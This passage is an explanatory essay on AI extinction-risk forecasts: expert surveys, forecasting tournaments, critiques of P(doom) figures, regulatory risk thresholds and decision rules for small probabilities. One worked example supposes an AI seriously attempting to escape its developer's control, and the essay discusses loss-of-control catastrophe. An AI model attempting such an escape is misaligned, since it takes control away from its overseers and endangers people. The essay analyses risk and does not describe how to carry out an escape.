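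The survey of AI researchers is better protected against this problem. Its organizers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and offered payment. About 15% took part, so the results could in principle still be quite biased. Suppose researchers who would say 5% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others. They would make up half of the replies but only a third of all researchers, and the true median would be below 5%.

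In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives some evidence against a bias that large. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the survey asked about extinction. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey out of worry about AI. The 5% is therefore hard to blame on a small group of activists, but it may still be inaccurate, since people who have given a question little thought have little to base an answer on.

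Selection also affected the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that prioritizes existential risk, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money by persuading one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

### What the wording does

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. One asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment, and another added "within the next 100 years". The median answer to both was 5%. The third asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome, and its median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. This is the conjunction fallacy again,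 though different people answered each version, as in the flood experiment.

Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance. Hubinger's figure is therefore not fringe among people who publish on AI, though it covers ten years and the researchers were thinking about a century or longer.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with the public, a new format with examples cut the median for extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million. This raises the question of whether the researchers also meant something far smaller than they wrote. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, and that it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5. But the public's median was 5% before the format changed. Grace makes a better argument, which is that researchers who had thought a lot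 about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures, and they had had time to notice if they really meant one in a million. Nobody has tried the new format on AI researchers, so the answer remains a guess.

### Mean and median

The researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%. Ten invented answers show how both can be true:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 78%

The median of this list is 5% and the mean is 16.2%. If the highest answer were 28% instead of 78%, the mean would fall to 11.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

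A newspaper can correctly report the same survey as 5%, using the median, or 16%, using the mean. The median describes a typical researcher. The mean is better for someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, just as someone unsure whether the world is dangerous or safe would take the arithmetic mean of the risks in the two cases. But a few careless, extreme answers can raise the mean a lot.

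People's forecasts differ widely, which neither figure shows. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters' estimates above zero, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest.

### How the tournament's short-range forecasts did

The tournament also included questions about the near future, partly to find out whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

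Four of the questions were about AI, and the forecasters had given the actual outcomes low probabilities.

| Actual outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

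AI reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in July 2025. That result favors the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but multiplying them is valid only if the outcomes are independent. Language models improved faster than expected at nearly everything, so the four outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four.

Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts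 more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. If five independent events each have a 5% chance, there is a 77% chance that none of them happens, so a forecaster who sees none of them happen can't tell whether the right figure was 5% or nearly zero. The success of the "no change" rule is therefore poor evidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe.

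The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of risk by 2100, so these results don't justify rejecting either the 0.38% or the 3% estimate. But the test was weak, because participants' scores were close together, which makes any link with their other beliefs hard to see. Skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may also have nothing to do with skill at predicting what a superintelligent AI would do. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

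### Forecasts of AI keep coming in slow

Since the tournament, forecasters have kept underestimating AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium problem. That summer, the top human and AI forecasters had still given only a 5% chance that AI would solve one during the year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

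These misses were in forecasts of what AI can do. Todd points out that forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now have been right. A catastrophe is also an effect on the world, so people who forecast test scores well won't necessarily forecast catastrophe well.

The tournament's own figures give a rough idea of how much the slow forecasts matter. The superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across the board, exists. They gave a 0.03% chance that AI would cause extinction by then. If extinction requires AGI, the chance of extinction given AGI was:

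0.03% / 20% = 0.15%

A superforecaster who became certain that AGI would exist by 2050, and changed nothing else, would therefore raise their forecast from 0.03% to 0.15%. The AI experts said 1.1%. Even if the experts were certain that AGI would come by then, they must have thought it at least seven times as dangerous as the superforecasters did. This comparison is approximate, because medians of different questions don't combine exactly and AGI that arrives sooner leaves more years for something to go wrong. Still, most of the gap between the groups came from disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be, and forecasts of AI progress don't test that.

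The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the 2026 panel forecast the risk of AI catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

| AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
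| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The bottom row applies to someone who accepts the panel's judgment and is convinced by recent events that progress will be rapid. Even that row implies a chance of only about 2% by September 2036. The panelists agreed that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt, but not on whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

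Another new survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seems far more alarming, but it defines catastrophe broadly. A "catastrophic" outcome could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The 272 experts surveyed judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of such an outcome between 2025 and 2030.

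The low threshold doesn't explain everything. The 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these give about a 16% chance by 2031. By comparison, 18 independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one. The 18 risks surely overlap, and some of them, such as false information, could cost $100 billion without any single event. But the two groups of experts, asked within a year of each other, were probably also just guessing differently.

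### Asking AI models

In July 2026 an AI model matched the superforecasters on a benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions, and in September the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. In its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median estimate from four leading models was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

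The models' long-range figures are two to three times the human panel's. The models can update as news arrives and answer hundreds of questions without tiring. But their track record, like the superforecasters', comes from questions that were resolved soon, and according to Alexander, AI forecasters have also been too slow on some subjects, including the pace of AI. The models were presumably also trained on many published P(doom) figures, so their agreement with people is weak evidence that people are right.

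### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability has no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not such a reason.

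They consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past cases, but they think nothing in the past is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones happen, but nobody has a theory like that for AI. The third is personal judgment. They argue that a forecaster's record, which is the usual reason to trust such judgment, can't help here.

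To show this, they imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true chances spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

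That conclusion goes too far. On 99% of those questions the two forecasters give equally good answers, so the scores mostly measure luck. If both answered the same questions, and all of the events had true chances below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. A larger error would be easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. Economists have already found that racetrack bettors overestimate the chances of horses at 100 to 1. Nobody has 300 events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the difficulty is the lack of similar cases, not the scoring.

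Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high P(doom) can be a sign of commitment. A forecaster who is unsure whether the chance is 0.1% or 5% also has a reason to lean toward 5%, because the logarithmic score penalizes a figure that is too low much more than one that is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are also reasons for underestimation, but don't discuss them because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict AI.

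### Replies

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how they can know what would increase that risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

AI Impacts points out that governments can't avoid guessing about the dangers of AI. A decision to let companies build it quickly depends on a guess, just as a decision to regulate them does, whether or not anyone writes the guess down. Grace accepts that the researchers' forecasts are unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates and a reason for more careful study. The survey does show that many people who work on AI worry about extinction, contrary to the earlier claim that none of them do.

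This reply justifies using the numbers to decide what to investigate. It gives weaker support for multiplying 5% by eight billion lives and setting spending by the result, because any error in the 5% carries through to the result. Doubting the 5% doesn't justify using zero, because anyone who calls the risk negligible is also giving an estimate, with no better track record to support it.

Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid hits Earth if nobody tries to stop it. Another reader pointed out that AI has no such starting point, because without people there would be no AI, and companies work on making it controllable partly so that customers will buy it. The replies don't solve this problem. A P(doom) can't be used to judge how much any precaution would help unless the forecaster states what people are assumed to do about the danger.

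Narayanan and Kapoor do favor forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, and Narayanan co-wrote the paper that introduced the 2026 panel. But the outcomes in these forecasts are hard to define. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought they could infer very little from it about when AI would replace workers.

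### The argument in autumn 2026

Hubinger's post brought this dispute to a much larger audience. Other researchers supported the warning, some with numbers and some without. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's phrase avoids false precision, but readers could take "meaningful" as 1% or 40%. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey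 favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

Shendruk objected that averaging experts' predictions only turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. But on the tournament's short-range questions, the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's, because people's separate mistakes partly canceled out. Averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares, however, and nobody can check whether the forecasters share one about extinction. Shendruk also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, such as fraud with faked videos, and that someone usually profits from the hype. The possibility of profit is a good reason to ask how a company's employee arrived at a number, but it isn't evidence that the number is too high.

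In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging numbers is useful, even if they are accurate. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast could have failed the company, because it didn't show that people would want the power in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of AI catastrophe was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to guard laboratories, power grids or AI companies' own computers. Harford sees more promise in forecasts of smaller losses, which people can check and which may help them judge larger ones. His column also shows how easily these figures change in retelling, since it gives the AI models' estimate for 2050 as under 5% when the institute had announced 6%.

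Gowers gave no estimate. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he did not know how alarmed to be. He describes the debate as having layers, which are the objections that first occur to people, the standard answers to those objections, and the replies to those answers. His own main objection had been that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now thinks of that as a first-layer argument, and he asks people who dismiss the risk to find out how the other side answers their objections. Working through the layers takes longer than comparing probability estimates, but two people who do it learn which step of the argument they disagree about.

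### Modeling smaller risks

Engineers would like to replace guesses about AI risk with the kind of models they use for nuclear reactors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, held to find out what prevents this. European rules already require developers of the most advanced AI to model its risks with "state of the art" methods, but the experts found no agreement about what those methods are.

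Two proposed methods deal mainly with cyberattacks and weapons. The first describes a particular attack and estimates how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. It then measures how much AI changes each number. The second draws a network of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Such a network can represent steps that tend to fail together, but the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods after defenders respond.

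Most current models avoid estimating how their numbers are related by assuming that they are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. A model with five numbers has ten pairs that could be related, and a model with ten numbers has 45. As with reactor pumps and mortgages, assuming independence can make a risk look far smaller than it is.

The data are also poor. Tests of AI show whether it has an ability, but not how often someone will use that ability to do harm. Incident reports often omit whether AI was involved. As criminals come to use AI routinely, researchers will also lose their baseline of attacks made without it. Experts can fill the gaps with judgment, but they struggle when they have no data to start from. Models like these may eventually produce defensible figures for AI-assisted hacking, because it happens often enough to check them, but their figures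 for extinction would still depend on the expert judgments they were meant to replace.

### Five questions for any forecast

Until better methods exist, readers can find out what a published number means by asking what outcome it covers, by what date, under what conditions, how it was produced, and what would change it. The outcome, date and conditions can matter more than who is forecasting. The figures below all come from the same panel of experts in the same few weeks.

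| Question | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| What outcome, by 2050? | 62% for an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2% for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people |
| By when? | 0.3% by 2030 | 5% by 2100 |
| Conditional on what? | 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow | 10% by 2100 if it is rapid |

Hubinger gives an outcome and a date, but not what he assumes about other people's efforts or how he reached his forecast. A forecaster who has multiplied the probabilities of several steps or counted past cases can show the working, and a critic can then challenge one part of it. Someone who is reporting a feeling should say so. The feeling may still deserve attention if the person has seen evidence that others haven't, but then it makes sense to ask for that evidence.

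The hardest question to answer is what would change a forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI spent eight weeks looking for near-term events that would bring their views closer together. Much of their disagreement rested on broader views of how the world works. The institute has also tried building trees of questions, in which forecasters say how their estimate would change if each event happened.

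The arithmetic of such a tree can show that someone hasn't thought their estimate through. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and says that a serious attempt by an AI to escape its developer's control would raise this to 19%. Suppose they also think such an attempt has a 25% chance of happening in the next two years. If the two years pass without one, their estimate has to fall to 7%, since 0.25 × 19% + 0.75 × 7% = 10%. If they would stay at 10% instead, their estimate now should be higher than 10%.

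## Deciding what to do about a one-in-ten risk

Whether to accept a 10% chance of disaster depends on what there is to gain and what would happen otherwise. A surgeon who thinks an operation has a 10% chance of killing the patient expects the patient to live, but would still refuse to take that risk to straighten a nose. The same surgeon might recommend an equally risky operation to someone who will otherwise die within weeks.

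A 10% risk can be unacceptable even though things will probably be fine, because "probably fine" is a forecast and "unacceptable" is a judgment about a choice. Fermi was making a forecast when he spoke of a "remote possibility", and Rabi replied with a judgment.

### From a house to humanity

Suppose a $300,000 house has a 0.1% chance of burning down this year, an expected loss of $300. An insurer has to charge more than that to cover its costs, perhaps $450, so homeowners as a group lose money on insurance. Buying it is still sensible, because losing $300,000 does a family more than a thousand times as much harm as losing $300. For someone who owns $400,000 in all, including the house, and minds every halving of their wealth equally, the insurance is worth up to $554.

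The table applies the same arithmetic to human extinction. The last column shows the value of removing a tenth of the risk, at $1 million per life. US government agencies have typically used more than $10 million per life.

| Chance of the loss | Expected loss on the house | Expected deaths from extinction | Value of removing a tenth of the extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30,000 | 800 million | $80 trillion |
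| 0.1% | $300 | 8 million | $800 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 0.03 cents | 8 | $800,000 |

If the risk is one in a billion, the precaution is worth a few engineers' annual salaries. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a year of US military spending. At 10%, it is worth about two-thirds of the world's annual economic output. That is far more than anyone could usefully spend, so the harder problem is finding precautions that work. People who put the risk at 0.1% and 10% should support many of the same precautions, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100, while someone who puts it at one in a billion should support hardly any of them.

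### Why a gambler shouldn't stake everything

Expected loss treats a disaster as a very large loss, but extinction also ends every later chance to recover. A gambler who goes broke has a smaller version of this problem. Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and can bet any amount each round, with a 90% chance of doubling the stake and a 10% chance of losing it. Staking everything each time gives the highest average result, about $35,700 after ten rounds. But that average comes entirely from the 35% of gamblers who win all ten rounds and end with $102,400, while the rest end with nothing. Anyone who keeps staking everything will eventually go broke.

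In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake to make money grow fastest in the long run. If p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked:

share to stake = p − (1 − p) / b

Here the share is 0.9 − 0.1 / 1, or 80%. If the gambler stakes 80% each time, wins nine times and loses once, the $100 becomes 100 × 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about $3,970. Someone who staked everything each time would have nothing, whichever round they lost. Under the Kelly rule, a gambler stakes everything only if winning is certain.

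Building an AI that could kill everyone risks losing everything, so the rule counts against it even if the odds are favorable. But the rule treats that loss as infinitely bad, so it forbids a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin as firmly as a 10% chance. Nobody can follow it literally, because humanity faces some risk of extinction whatever it does. Refusing to build AI also puts everything at risk if AI would have prevented some other catastrophe.

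The practical lesson is to take smaller risks where possible. AI companies can do this by building slightly more capable systems, watching how they fail and fixing the faults before going further. This works only if early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones that people can learn from them.

### What regulators accept

US aviation rules allow a failure to be more likely if it does less harm. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *AC 25.1309-1B*, gives these levels for failures of an airliner's systems.

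| Worst effect of the failure | Highest accepted chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Physical distress for passengers, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They assumed one severe accident per million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of such accidents, so they set a target of 1 in 10 million for all system failures together. They then assumed that an airliner had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the target equally among them. The resulting limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single kind of failure, and the FAA warns that it isn't a goal for the accident rate.

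*Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000) sets out the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted in 1986. For people living near a reactor, the risk of dying promptly in a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying promptly in other accidents. There is a similar goal for cancer. The NRC also aims to keep each reactor's chance of severe core damage to no more than 1 in 10,000 per year. With about 95 reactors, that allows roughly a 9% chance per decade of severe core damage somewhere in the US. The NRC can accept a risk of nearly one in ten because a damaged core doesn't necessarily kill anyone, as Three Mile Island showed.

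The health goals are not strict limits. In its rules for new kinds of reactor, the NRC (2026) accepts them as one approach and lets companies propose others. A public comment that the agency printed with its reply puts the goal for prompt deaths at 5 in 10 million per year.

Limits for chemicals that cause cancer depend on who is exposed. The World Health Organization's guideline for benzene in drinking water corresponds to at most 1 extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. US workplace rules have accepted risks closer to 1 in 1,000. According to the US National Academies, the workplace regulator has called such risks "acceptable" without claiming they are insignificant. In a 1980 case about benzene, the US Supreme Court's main opinion suggested that a reasonable person might consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death significant, but that a one-in-a-billion chance clearly wasn't.

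Estimates for AI are far above most of these levels. Spread evenly over the decade, Hubinger's lower bound gives each person about a 1 in 95 chance per year of being killed by AI, or 21,000 times the NRC's goal for prompt deaths among a reactor's neighbors. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, around 100 times the goal. The chance of extinction would have to be below about 1 in 200,000 per decade to meet the goal. Someone can therefore think Hubinger's estimate is much too high and still believe AI is more dangerous than the NRC's goal for a reactor allows.

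The comparison is imperfect, because engineers can test parts for thousands of hours and check their calculations against accident records. Nobody has measured how often superhuman AI fails, so nobody could show that a particular system met a limit of 1 in 200,000. The harms the FAA considers are also much smaller than extinction, since its most severe category starts at two deaths. This is a reason to want a stricter limit for extinction, even though compliance would be harder to prove.

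One aviation rule requires manufacturers to assume that any single part can fail, however unlikely that is, and to design the airplane so that the failure isn't catastrophic. AI companies could apply the same principle without agreeing on how likely an AI catastrophe is, for example by making sure that one missed test or one stolen password can't lead to disaster.

### Price's "big bang, low bar"

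The FAA's table puts numbers on the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) thinks people forget this in public debate. He wants a slogan for it as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and suggests the title of his paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday because AI was already causing harm. Price, who doesn't claim to know how likely doomsday is, objects that dismissing such a large risk requires near certainty, and that the journal's editors couldn't have had the expertise to be that sure. Price also sees no need to choose between present and future dangers, since the same laws will have to deal with both.

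The argument relies on the philosopher Heather Douglas's point that how much evidence people should demand depends on which mistake would do more harm. Emergency-room doctors investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

Price thinks NASA got this wrong with *Challenger*. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for hours that the cold made the seals dangerous. A NASA manager replied, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The managers should have had to show that the launch was safe, but instead the engineers had to prove that it wasn't.

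Price suggests using the accident rate of commercial flights as a very rough upper limit for AI risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, that rate is about one accident per 10 million flights. A single 1 in 10 million risk of killing everyone has an expected loss of 800 lives.

Price's rule says when to take a risk seriously, which is cheaper than acting on it. The bar for a particular precaution also depends on its cost:

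lowest risk worth acting on = cost of the precaution / (size of the loss × share of the risk removed)

If each life is valued at $1 million, human extinction would be a loss of $8,000 trillion. A $1 billion research program that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth paying for if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 800,000. A $1 trillion program that did the same would be worth paying for only if the chance were above 1 in 800, or about 0.13%. A very small chance of extinction is therefore enough to justify studying the danger, but measures that would disrupt the economy require a much higher one.

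Price admits that the probabilities for AI are rough, but replies that risk managers routinely use rough expert judgments when a choice can't be avoided. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for exact numbers, but the judgments still need some evidence behind them. The same low standard of evidence applies to serious dangers that might come from delaying AI.

### Pascal's mugging

If a worse outcome always lowers the probability needed to justify acting, people can lower it as far as they like by describing something worse. Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story about the mathematician Blaise Pascal, which *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) retells and continues. A stranger in a dark alley claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance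 that this is true, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, so he should hand over the wallet. If he still hesitates, the stranger can promise more. The same trick works with threats, so anyone willing to invent a large enough disaster could control everyone else's decisions.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. It is hard to decide what counts as very small. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen gives three proposed cutoffs, two of them from the 18th century.

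| Cutoff | 10% or 1% | 0.01% | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Counts | Exactly at the cutoff | Ignored |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | Counts | Counts | Counts |

None of these cutoffs would let anyone ignore a 10% or 1% chance of AI catastrophe. Price makes the same point in reply to the mugging objection, writing that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". Anyone dismissing the risk on these grounds first has to show that the true probability is thousands of times lower, using an argument reliable enough to support such a low estimate.

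Everyday precautions also suggest a low cutoff for dismissing risks. In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022), Gregory Lewis points out that jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet pilots plan for an engine failure before every takeoff, and people consider this ordinary care. Lewis concludes that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as a Pascal's mugging, although it may still not be worth preventing.

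### Problems with ignoring small chances

Whether a risk falls below a cutoff depends on how people divide it up. Buffon chose a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which sensible people ignore. But a man who faces that risk every day for ten years has a 31% chance of dying. Hubinger's lower bound comes to about 1 in 35,000 a day, so a government that applied Buffon's cutoff to each day's risk would never act on it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* makes the same point with a 1-in-100 risk per century, which is about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) argues that every theory with a cutoff has this problem.

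Lewis gives the example of crossing the road without looking. The risk each time is tiny, but it adds up over a lifetime, as it does for car trips. Choosing a single policy for every crossing, such as always looking, avoids the mistake of dismissing each small risk on its own, but then someone has to decide how long a period and how many people the policy covers.

Ignoring chances below a cutoff can also stop people from cooperating. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defense systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if each operator ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, nobody fires.

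A more careful version, called tail discounting, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores only the unlikely extremes at each end. Kosonen says this solves the problem of how to divide up outcomes, but someone could exploit its followers by getting them to pay for something they could have kept for free. According to Cibinel (2023), any precise method of discounting leads either back to chasing tiny chances or to circular preferences.

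Giving up cutoffs doesn't solve everything either. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive results. Suppose someone is sure to get one extra year of good life. They can trade this for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 20,700 of them the person has a one-in-a-billion chance of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly get nothing. Someone who accepts this result is reckless. Someone who refuses one of the trades is timid, because they turn down a vast gain to avoid a slight drop in the odds. Someone who prefers each trade to the one before, but still prefers the original year to the final gamble, has circular preferences.

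One of Lewis's readers suggests looking at where a probability comes from rather than how small it is. Astronomers could have good evidence that a new telescope has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, while the mugger has no evidence for his claim, which could be wrong by any amount. Lewis would rather lower a poorly supported estimate and then take the result at face value. Someone who distrusts forecasts of AI catastrophe might divide 10% by 100, but the resulting 0.1% is still well above the risks that pilots train for.

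### The cost of waiting

Precautions can do harm too. After the Fukushima accident, Germany closed many of its nuclear reactors early and burned more coal. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Slowing AI could similarly delay new medicines or leave people less prepared for a pandemic.

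About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Suppose it would also end the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics, which Ord put at 1 in 30 over a century. That risk averages 0.034% a year, or 2.7 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. A year's delay would then lead to 8.7 million more expected deaths, so to be worthwhile it would have to lower the chance of extinction by AI by at least 0.11 percentage points.

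| Chance that AI causes extinction | Share of that risk a one-year delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1.1% |
| 1% | About 11% |
| 0.1% | More than all of it |

On these assumptions, a year's delay is easy to justify at a 10% risk but impossible at 0.1%. Different assumptions could change that result. AI might prevent far more deaths than assumed, or it might help someone create the pandemic. A delay in one country might remove no risk if companies elsewhere continue. People could also hold back the most dangerous systems while still using AI to develop medicines.

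The calculation also leaves out future generations. Counting them favors caution, because they would never exist if humanity died out but would mostly be unaffected by a year's delay. Another reason for caution is that people can end a delay if the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared, though this doesn't help anyone who dies waiting for a cure.

### Living with the risk

A government can change the risk from AI far more than most individuals can, so governments and individuals should respond to it differently. In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working on alignment at OpenAI, argues that society should prepare for catastrophe even if it is unlikely, but that individuals should mostly plan for the futures in which it doesn't happen. Barak notes that Americans and Russians went about their lives during the Cold War despite a real chance of nuclear war. Where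 people have some control over a danger, Barak recommends taking sensible precautions, such as wearing a seat belt, and then not dwelling on it.

For most personal decisions, this is good advice at 10%. If the lower bound is right, someone who stops saving for retirement because of Hubinger's estimate will still face old age in nine cases out of ten. The same reasoning applies to leaving school or giving up on having children. The advice would be much weaker at Yudkowsky's 95%, and Barak limits it to people who don't think doom is nearly certain.

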